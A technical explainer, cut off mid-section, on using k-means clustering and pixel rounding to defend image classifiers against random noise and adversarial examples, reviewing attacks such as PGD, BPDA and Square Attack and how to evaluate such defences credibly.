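# Clustering inputs with k-means as a defence against random and adversarial noise, and what it costs to run

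## Noise, k-means and attackers who know the defence

Input clustering is a defence against small, misleading changes to a machine-learning classifier's input. Before the classifier runs, the defender groups similar elements of the input (pixels, image patches, frames of sound, words) and replaces each element with a representative of its group. A small change should then disappear, because the altered element still falls in the same group and gets the same representative. How well this works depends largely on where the change came from. A defence that handles camera sensor noise well can still give no protection against an attacker who has read the defender's source code.

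### Pixels, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes an array of numbers as input. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. These 3,072 values are whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), and programs often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose parameters have been tuned on labelled examples. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

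A perturbation is any change to this array. It is random if it arises without regard to the classifier, as sensor noise does, and adversarial if someone chose it to make the classifier make a mistake. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) show a photograph of a bagel that a classifier labels a piano after a change no human viewer would notice.

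Researchers limit the size of such changes because an attacker without a limit could turn the picture into one of a different object. The limit is called the budget, ε. Under an L∞ budget, no single value may change by more than ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, which lets each of the 3,072 values move up or down by at most 8 levels. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could make that change, or could move three values all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the picture alone.

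An adversarial perturbation can change a score far more than a random perturbation of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √3,072, or 55, times the effect of a single value. An attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the value's weight, so all the effects add up and the score shifts by 3,072 times the effect of a single value.

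This is why passing random tests is little evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random draws. A million trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. By contrast, if a capable attacker tries hard to find an error within the budget and cannot, random noise within the same budget is unlikely to cause one.

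Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. A stronger attack may exist, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on that same quantity. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget produces an error.

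### The k-means algorithm

k-means divides points into k groups and represents each group by its mean. The user chooses k. A point may be a grey value (one number), a colour (three) or a patch of an image (many), and the procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Choose k starting centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

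k-means++, a popular method for the first step, picks one point at random as a centre. To spread the centres out, it then picks each further centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre chosen so far.

The algorithm tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is a point and c(i) is the centre of its group. Step 2 cannot increase J, because it assigns every point to the nearest centre. Step 3 cannot increase J either, because the mean of a group is the position with the smallest sum of squared distances to the group's points. The points can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the procedure must stop, though it may not stop at the best division. Users therefore often run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Each round compares every point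 with every centre, and this computation matters when a defence runs k-means on every image.

Take six grey values, 10, 20, 30, 180, 200 and 220, with k = 2 and deliberately poor starting centres at 10 and 20.

| Round | Centres | Groups after assignment | J | Centres after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 20 | {10} and {20, 30, 180, 200, 220} | 98,100 | 10 and 130 |
| 2 | 10 and 130 | {10, 20, 30} and {180, 200, 220} | 16,000 | 20 and 200 |
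| 3 | 20 and 200 | {10, 20, 30} and {180, 200, 220} | 1,000 | 20 and 200 |

Nothing changes group in the third round, so the algorithm stops, and the six values become 20, 20, 20, 200, 200 and 200.

Replacing points with their group's mean works well against random noise. If each of n pixels in a group carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in their mean has standard deviation σ/√n. In a group of a hundred pixels, a standard deviation of 8 grey levels falls to 0.8. This calculation assumes that the noise does not push pixels into another group and that the errors are independent, but an attacker can violate both assumptions.

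### Clustering in front of a classifier

A defended classifier of this kind computes F(T(x)), where x is the input, F is the classifier and T replaces each element of x with a codeword, the nearest member of a small set called the codebook. This replacement is called quantisation, or pixel discretisation when the elements are pixels. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat every such T as a clustering in which pixels that share a codeword form a cluster, even if the defender only rounded them. The attacker looks for an input z within ε of x for which F(T(z)) is wrong.

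Defences differ in where the codebook comes from. The defender can fix it in advance, for instance by rounding every value to 0 or 255. The defender can also run k-means or a related algorithm on the pixels of a whole training set, then use the same codebook for every later image. Or the defender can run k-means on each new image, so that the codewords come from that image's own pixels.

This choice affects whether an attacker's perturbation survives. Suppose the six grey values above make up a tiny image, and the attacker adds 8 to all of them. If the codewords 20 and 200 were learned beforehand, the values 18, 28 and 38 still become 20 and the other three still become 200, which removes the perturbation. If k-means runs on the altered image instead, its centres are 28 and 208. The full perturbation remains because changing the image also changed the codebook.

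A fixed codebook has a different weakness, at the borders between codewords. With codewords of 20 and 200, the border lies at 110. A pixel of 105 becomes 20, but if an attacker raises it by 8, to 113, it becomes 200, so T turns a change of 8 levels into a change of 180. According to Chen and colleagues, codewords that are far apart are harder to confuse but lose detail, which lowers clean accuracy, while closely spaced codewords keep the detail but leave many pixels near enough to a border to be pushed across it.

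### Gradients, and what T does to them

Training a neural network and attacking it use the same two steps. A forward pass runs the input through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter or pixel. Engineers training the network use the gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises.

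Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard procedure for doing this (the "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up). In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a reference attack, the attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

x ← Π( x + s · sign(∇L) )

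where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, s is the step size, and Π returns any value that has left the permitted range to its edge. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at its original value of 100 and has a positive gradient throughout goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and Π puts it back at 108. Under an L2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself and Π shortens the whole change when it grows too long.

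Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. They also used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that PGD perturbs during training. The attacker maximises the loss within the budget, and the trainer picks the parameters that minimise this maximum.

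PGD needs a useful gradient, though, and T removes it. With a fixed codebook, T is constant between borders and jumps at each one, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the borders, where it does not exist. For example, changing a pixel from 105 to 105.1 leaves its codeword at 20, so the loss does not change. The chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by that zero derivative, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

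When k-means runs on each image, however, raising one of the n pixels in a group by a small amount h raises the group's mean by h/n, and so raises the output for every pixel in the group. Software that treats the codebook as a fixed lookup ignores this effect. In both cases, the derivative doesn't show that a slightly larger change would move the pixel to another group.

An attacker without a gradient has less information for finding misleading inputs, but those inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows this in a study of nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, incorrect, random or numerically unusable. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the defences'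 designers had set for attackers.

### Attacks that get past T

They handled non-differentiable steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real T in the forward pass, so the loss is exact, and replaces T with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The simplest approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With the identity, the attacker quantises x, runs the network on T(x), computes the gradient there, and applies it to x as if T did not exist.

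This works because T(x) is close to x by design. A staircase with many small steps climbs at the same average rate as a straight line drawn through it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out over many steps, so BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

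With only a few codewords the steps are wide and the straight line is a crude fit. Chen and colleagues use a closer one, a soft assignment:

g(x) = Σₜ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

This is a weighted mean of all the codewords cₜ, with more weight on nearer ones. For colours, |x − cₜ| becomes the distance between two colours. With the codewords 20 and 200 again and a pixel of 105, the soft assignment gives 105.5 for α = 0.01, close to the pixel itself; 68.4 for α = 0.1; and 20.01 for α = 1, almost exactly the output of T. As α grows, g approaches T and becomes flat like T. Its slope at 105 falls from about 7 for α = 0.1 to below 0.02 for α = 1. The attacker therefore has to tune α between these extremes. Chen and colleagues set it to 10 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and to 0.1 for colour images.

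For grey values under an L∞ budget, the soft assignment probably improves the attack little over the identity, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and the soft assignment never reverses that sign. This argument does not hold for colours. Each codeword is then a triple, so increasing a pixel's red value may move it to a codeword with a different green value, an effect the identity does not capture.

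Some clustering defences are random, because k-means starts from random centres or because the defender adds noise before clustering. The same image then yields a different gradient on every run, and a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. An attacker can respond with gradient averaging, which the literature calls expectation over transformation, or EOT, after a technique from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The target becomes the average loss over the defence's randomness. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws the random choices r₁, …, rₙ, computes a gradient for each and steps along the mean:

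∇E[L] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(rᵢ)

Each of these gradients can itself pass through a BPDA stand-in, which is what a random and non-differentiable defence calls for.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and got useful gradients by averaging over ten random draws at each step. Another of the nine defences they examined randomly resized and padded the image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Averaging gradients reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

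Other attacks use no gradients. The attacker submits inputs and sees either the scores for every class or only the winning label. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents a strong method for attackers who see the scores. In its L∞ version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted at random by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. At each later step, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each channel, and submits the result. The attacker keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.

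Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per image, but most images need far fewer. Against ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, with ε = 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average and failed on 0.0% of 1,000 test images. Quantisation offers no special protection against this attack, because a square can shift a whole block of pixels by as much as 2ε at once, which may take them across a border that an infinitesimal step would never reach.

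Square Attack can also show when PGD overestimates a network's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried both on an MNIST network whose gradients are known to be unreliable for PGD, with an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD left 36.0% of the images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Randomised defences can make query-only attacks fail too, as Carlini and colleagues warned about the methods available in 2019, so a good result against Square Attack alone is weak evidence that a defence that adds noise is robust.

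### What a credible evaluation includes

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may do and knows. For most defences of this kind, the attacker wants any wrong label and may change the input within ε. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker understands the defence in full, which makes the attack white-box. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as new random choices for each input. A fixed codebook probably does not qualify, because anyone who can see the scores could extract it by raising one pixel step by step and noting where the scores jump.

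The attack also has to be adaptive, meaning it is designed for the particular defence it faces. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what the new one required.

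The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient steps on a well-chosen loss, and they included the preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that nobody can automate the work. For a clustering defence, a serious attack would at least target F(T(x)) as a whole, try the identity and several values of α as stand-ins, average over any randomness, and add a query-only attack as a check.

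Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a reader suspect the attack and not credit the defence:

- One large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- A query-only attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lower accuracy, or accuracy stays high under an enormous one.

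The limiting case for the last symptom is an L∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Yet the paper on SABRE, a defence that cleans up the input before classification, reported accuracy of about 92.66% at that budget. On a speech task, it reported higher accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack (95.40%) than with no attack (83.57%). IEEE S&P, a top security conference, accepted the paper for 2024.

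*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the figures to ordinary mistakes in the evaluation. SABRE's preprocessing was already differentiable, but the evaluation code still applied BPDA to it, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Fixing this error and running the attack for 100 iterations instead of 7 reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0%.

A later version of the code rounded values to eight levels inside the defence, which makes it directly relevant to pixel clustering. The rounding made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to keep 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy. A high PGD score for a defence that quantises its input is therefore almost no evidence of robustness unless the evaluators say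 how they obtained a gradient.

The SABRE paper based its claim of adaptive robustness on AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no tuning and includes Square Attack. Carlini objects that no attack is adaptive in isolation, and notes that AutoAttack's creators present it as a complement to adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is still a sensible first test.

Evaluators should count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, they may have fooled the classifier on the same half of the images or on opposite halves, and in the second case the true robust accuracy is 0%. Evaluators should also report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, since a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable but useless. Carlini and colleagues also recommend adding random noise of increasing strength, which tests a claim about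 noise directly, and removing parts of the defence one at a time to see which ones contribute to robustness.

Adversarial training is the natural baseline. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, and could not refute its designers' claims. A clustering defence is hard to justify if it scores lower than this or adds nothing when combined with adversarial training. A proof would establish a defence's robustness on a given set of test inputs, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reported that certified defences were still less robust than adversarial training.

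Slowing an attack down does not make a defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, but succeeds equally often against both, the two defences are equally robust. A defence that runs k-means on every image forces the attacker to run it at every step too, which slows the evaluation but does not raise robust accuracy.

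## Rounding pixels to a fixed grid

The simplest codebook is a set of evenly spaced values that the defender fixes without looking at any images. This defence is usually called bit-depth reduction. A pixel value from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, and the defence keeps only b bits of precision, which leaves k = 2ᵇ codewords. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed it in *Feature Squeezing* as one of two ways to simplify an image before classification that need little computation. The other is smoothing.

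For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the rule is

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The codewords are 0, 1/(k − 1), 2/(k − 1) and so on up to 1, and the borders lie halfway between them. With 3 bits there are 8 codewords, 1/7 apart, or about 36 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A grey value of 98 becomes 109, because 98/255 × 7 is 2.69, which rounds to 3, and 3/7 of 255 is 109. With 1 bit, everything below one half turns black and everything else turns white.

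*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for testing defences, omits the 0.5 from the rounding formula, so values always round down. With 1 bit, this version would turn every pixel black unless it was already fully white.

Xu and colleagues argued that a classifier needs far fewer than 256 values per colour channel, and that the surplus gives attackers more ways to alter an image. Rounding merges many slightly different images into one, which leaves fewer distinct inputs to search. They claimed that this would reduce an attacker's opportunities without hurting clean accuracy, and pointed out that people can hardly tell a photograph with 4 bits per channel from the original.

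Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence on its own. An attacker who knows about 1-bit rounding can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. They instead used rounding to detect attacks, by comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and rounded images. Later papers have tested rounding as a standalone defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) included 3-bit rounding among five defences, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses rounding as a baseline.

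### How many pixels cross a border

A short calculation shows what rounding does to a perturbation. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are 8 codewords, and therefore 7 borders. An attacker with a budget of ε = 8/255 can push a value across a border if the value lies within ε of it on either side. Each border thus has a vulnerable strip of width 2ε around it, and the seven strips cover

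7 × 2 × 8/255 = 0.44

of the range. The attacker can change the codeword of 44% of the values.

Only some of those crossings help the attacker, because a value just below a border can only cross upwards and a value just above it can only cross downwards. For about half of them, crossing raises the loss. The attacker pushes those across and leaves the rest on their own side. As a result, 22% of the values jump by 1/7, which is about 4.6 times ε, and the other 78% do not change. Averaged over the whole image, the harmful shift is 0.22 × 4.6ε, or ε, which is the same shift the attacker would achieve without rounding. Rounding therefore gives no protection if the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights of equal size.

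Now replace the attacker with Gaussian noise, random changes that follow the bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ = 8/255. A value at distance d from a border crosses it if the noise in that direction exceeds d. Adding up this probability over all distances, on both sides of all k − 1 borders, gives the share of values that cross:

(k − 1) × 2 ∫₀^∞ P(noise > d) dd = (k − 1) · σ · √(2/π)

The factor √(2/π) is about 0.80, so with 8 codewords the share is 7 × 0.80 × 8/255, or 17.5%. These values also jump by 1/7, but the directions of the jumps are unrelated to the classifier, so most of their effects on the score cancel.

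Rounding erases the random noise in 82.5% of the values but enlarges it in the rest, so the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) rises from 8 grey levels to about 15. The attacker's advantage over random noise on a CIFAR-10 image falls from 55-fold to 29-fold, but only because rounding makes the random noise worse.

The same calculation for other grids gives these figures, with ε and σ both at 8 grey levels:

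| | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values an attacker can push across a border | 6.3% | 44% | 94% |
| Values that Gaussian noise moves across | 2.5% | 17.5% | 37% |
| Size of one jump, in multiples of ε | 32 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Root-mean-square random change after rounding, in grey levels | 40 | 15 | 11 |

A finer grid has more borders, but pixels that cross them make smaller jumps, so the attacker's average harmful shift equals ε in all three columns. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that simplifying the input poorly may enlarge a perturbation. When pixel values are evenly spread, every uniform grid enlarges the perturbation of pixels that cross a border.

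This result assumes that pixel values are evenly spread. If most pixels instead sit close to a codeword and far from any border, rounding removes small perturbations, whether random or adversarial, almost completely. Whether pixels are distributed this way has to be checked for each dataset, and it explains most of the differences between the measured results.

Rounding also changes unperturbed images. With 8 codewords, it can move a value by up to half the gap between codewords, or 18 grey levels. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) points out that this error depends on the pixel's intensity. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar intensities, so their errors are correlated, which makes the error more like an adversarial perturbation than random noise. In a photograph of a clear sky, for example, a smooth gradient breaks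 into bands, and a classifier that wasn't trained on images with such bands may make mistakes.

### Random noise on ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents ImageNet-C, a common test of random noise built to measure the effect of ordinary image damage rather than worst-case attacks. The benchmark uses digitally degraded photographs from ImageNet, a large collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Three of the types are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Gaussian noise is the kind used in the calculation above. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles.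 Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, scatters extreme values over the picture.

Rounding cannot remove impulse noise of this kind, because 0 and 1 are codewords on every grid and T leaves them unchanged. For Gaussian noise, the benefit depends on how much accuracy the noise has taken away. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, only from severity 3, and shot noise only from severity 4. A defence therefore has little to gain at the mild levels for a network like CLIP, and at the higher levels the noise carries more pixels across the borders between codewords.

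Xu and colleagues tested rounding against attacks but not random noise, as did the later studies that tried to break it, so none of them gives an ImageNet-C figure. The calculation suggests that rounding alone would make Gaussian noise in a typical photograph somewhat worse. A network retrained on rounded images might still cope better than one that was not. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence gave substantial robustness to common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it, so a defence that fails against attackers can still be useful here. A test on CIFAR-10 would not show whether rounding helps with larger photographs, because the 2018 paper found that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on bigger ones.

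### Attacks that take no account of rounding

The original evidence for rounding came from tests against attackers who did not know about it. Xu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, used them in up to eleven attacks on the undefended classifier, and rounded the resulting images. The table gives the average over all attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset and rounding | Clean accuracy, before → after rounding | Accuracy under attack, before → after rounding |
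|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.43% → 99.33% | 13.00% → 62.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 bits | 94.84% → 94.55% | 2.27% → 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.84% → 93.11% | 2.27% → 44.82% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 69.70% → 68.00% | 2.78% → 52.11% |

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with 4 bits, it was 84% under the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen error, and 21% under the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full ε in a single step. It was 7% or 10%, depending on the target class, under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, but by large amounts. Replacing each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood raised those two figures to 88% and 85%, because an isolated extreme value is rarely the median.

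Xu and colleagues suspected that the weaker results against the fast gradient sign method came from its larger perturbations. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) found the same pattern on the Inception-v3 network. With pixels rounded to 4 bits, accuracy was 73.3% under DeepFool, another minimal-change attack, and 12.65% under a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. Gaussian blurring did much better against the repeated attack, at 76.45%.

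These results are better explained by where the attacks stop than by rounding erasing small perturbations. An attack that minimises its perturbation stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which leaves the image so close to the point where the label changes that almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by comparing rounding (bit-depth reduction) with two forms of compression and with added uniform and Gaussian noise. When each defence moved the image the same Euclidean distance, all of them, including added noise, restored similar shares of the correct labels, with peaks of about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

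If that is how rounding helps, the attacker only has to change the image slightly more than is needed to change the label. When Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using a method designed to defeat bit-depth reduction, its accuracy fell to 0.70%, from 93.01% on clean images. The attacker did not need to know which defence was in use. Images designed to withstand random Laplace noise instead of rounding reduced the rounded classifier's accuracy to 23.35%.

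### Attacks that take rounding into account

He, Wei and colleagues published the first detailed attack on rounding in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), within months of the original paper. They minimised the sum of the perturbation's squared L2 length and a penalty for a correct classification. Because rounding has no useful gradient, they ran the optimiser on the network without it. After every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

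With 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image tried, at a mean L2 length of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 to cross the single border, so a length of 3.86 is enough to flip about 60 of the 784 pixels. With 2 bits, the first border is at 1/6, much closer to black, and the mean length fell to 1.69. From 3 bits upwards, it was about the same as with no defence.

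On CIFAR-10 with 3 bits, the attack again succeeded on every image. The mean length of the perturbation more than quadrupled, from 0.214 to 0.945, but was still small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, it would change each by about 4 grey levels, and He and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. The true minimum is probably lower, because their method used no gradient information about T and relied on the optimiser finding, by chance, images that survived rounding.

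The detector was not much harder to defeat. It runs the classifier on the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predicted class probabilities differ too much. Xu and colleagues reported that, against attacks not designed to evade it, its best versions caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting roughly 5% of clean images. He and colleagues searched for altered images that were misclassified but kept the difference below the threshold, and succeeded on every image in both datasets they tried. The mean length of the alteration on MNIST was 4.76, about 23% more than for rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, less than the 0.945 for rounding alone, which is another sign that the 0.945 figure overstated the effort required.

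Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They ran the same attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images, counting any wrong label as a success. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced unrecognisable digits. When they clipped each pixel's change to at most 0.3, the success rate dropped to 1%. This last test is weak because the attack had not searched for perturbations within the limit, and clipping a perturbation afterwards can easily ruin it. An attack constrained to the limit from the start would probably have done better.

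Chen and colleagues ran attacks of that kind with an L∞ budget set in advance. They used BPDA, with the soft assignment as the stand-in for T, on the classifiers with rounding and ordinary PGD on those without. The table shows some of their results. "Normal" training uses only clean images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothes, and GTSRB of colour photographs of German traffic signs.

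| Dataset and training | ε | k | Clean accuracy, before → after rounding | Robust accuracy, before → after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.3 | 2 | 99.17% → 98.76% | 0.00% → 75.39% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.40% → 98.18% | 92.72% → 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 0.1 | 2 | 91.18% → 77.18% | 0.00% → 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 2 | 86.26% → 82.68% | 71.53% → 66.52% |
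| CIFAR-10, normal | 2/255 | 8 | 95.01% → 83.66% | 4.20% → 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 32 | 87.25% → 87.20% | 45.50% → 47.20% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 16 | 94.11% → 93.85% | 74.34% → 75.66% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 8 | 96.40% → 94.00% | 5.20% → 12.90% |

On MNIST, rounding gives a classifier that had no robustness a robust accuracy of 75.39%, and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It also improves a classifier that adversarial training had already made robust. Rounding works much less well on the other datasets.

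The gain of 1.7 points for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier is probably not real protection. The 32 codewords are about 8.2 grey levels apart, so no pixel value is more than about 4.1 levels from the border between two codewords. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can move every pixel to another codeword, so rounding cannot have blocked the perturbation. More likely, BPDA's approximate gradients made the attack slightly weaker than PGD. The same doubt applies to the ImageNet result, because the attack took only ten steps with or without rounding, and BPDA often needs more steps than PGD.

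Retraining gave the biggest improvement on colour images. When Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier further on clean images rounded to 2 codewords per channel, it reached 46.44% robust accuracy, up from 4.20% with no rounding, and 80.38% clean accuracy. But the perturbation budget was only 2/255. Adversarial training without rounding achieves almost the same robust accuracy (45.50%) at four times that budget, with higher clean accuracy (87.25%).

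### Why MNIST is different

MNIST shows white strokes on a black background, and nearly all of its pixels are close to 0 or 1. 1-bit rounding splits pixel values at 0.5, and hardly any pixels are near that value. As Xu and colleagues explain, a change of 0.3 cannot alter the codeword of a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 could flip 60% of them, or 470 pixels per image. Chen and colleagues calculated that in the median MNIST image, the attacker can flip only 47 of the 784 pixels. I expect these are mostly where the strokes fade into the background, and an attacker restricted to them has much less control over the classifier's input.

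This protection depends on how far the attack can change each pixel. The L∞ budget of 0.3 is too small to move most pixels across the rounding threshold, so 1-bit rounding kept 75.39% robust accuracy in one study. The attack by He and colleagues had no per-pixel limit and could move a few dozen pixels across the threshold, so 1-bit rounding failed on every image in that study.

Fashion-MNIST has the same image size, number of classes and single grey channel as MNIST, but rounding to 2 codewords lowers its clean accuracy by 14 points. Even at a budget of 0.1, a third of the MNIST budget, robust accuracy reaches only 38.07%. Clothes have shading and texture in intermediate greys, so a border at 0.5 removes detail that the classifier needs and leaves more pixels close enough for an attacker to push across it. With adversarial training, rounding lowers robust accuracy by 5 points. A defender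 who knew where a dataset's pixel values lie could choose codewords to suit them, which is the idea behind codebooks learned from data.

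## One codebook learned from a whole dataset

Chen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a fixed grid with single-pixel images in which one class has values near 0.6 and the other has values near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes white, so no classifier can tell them apart. Codewords of 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes distinct and put the border at 0.8, where there are no pixels for noise to push across. In their 2019 paper at the security conference EuroS&P, they asked whether codewords fitted to a dataset would also protect real images better.

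### Choosing codewords from the data

The method pools the pixels of all training images and chooses k codewords from the pool. For colour images, each codeword is a whole colour, whereas rounding treats the channels separately.

Their own algorithm looks for common values that are far apart:

1. Count how often each pixel value occurs.
2. Add the most frequent value to the codebook.
3. Delete every pixel within a distance r of that value.
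4. Repeat until the codebook has k codewords.

Chen and colleagues call this density estimation, with counting as its simplest form. The distance between two pixels is their largest difference in any channel. Suppose the training images contain 500 pixels with grey value 0, 200 with value 3, 40 with value 90, 150 with value 250 and 300 with value 255. With r = 60, the first codeword is 0, the most common value, and the 3s are deleted because they are within 60 of it. The second codeword is 255, so the 250s are deleted too, and the third is 90. Without the deletions, the third codeword would be 3, which is almost a duplicate of the first.

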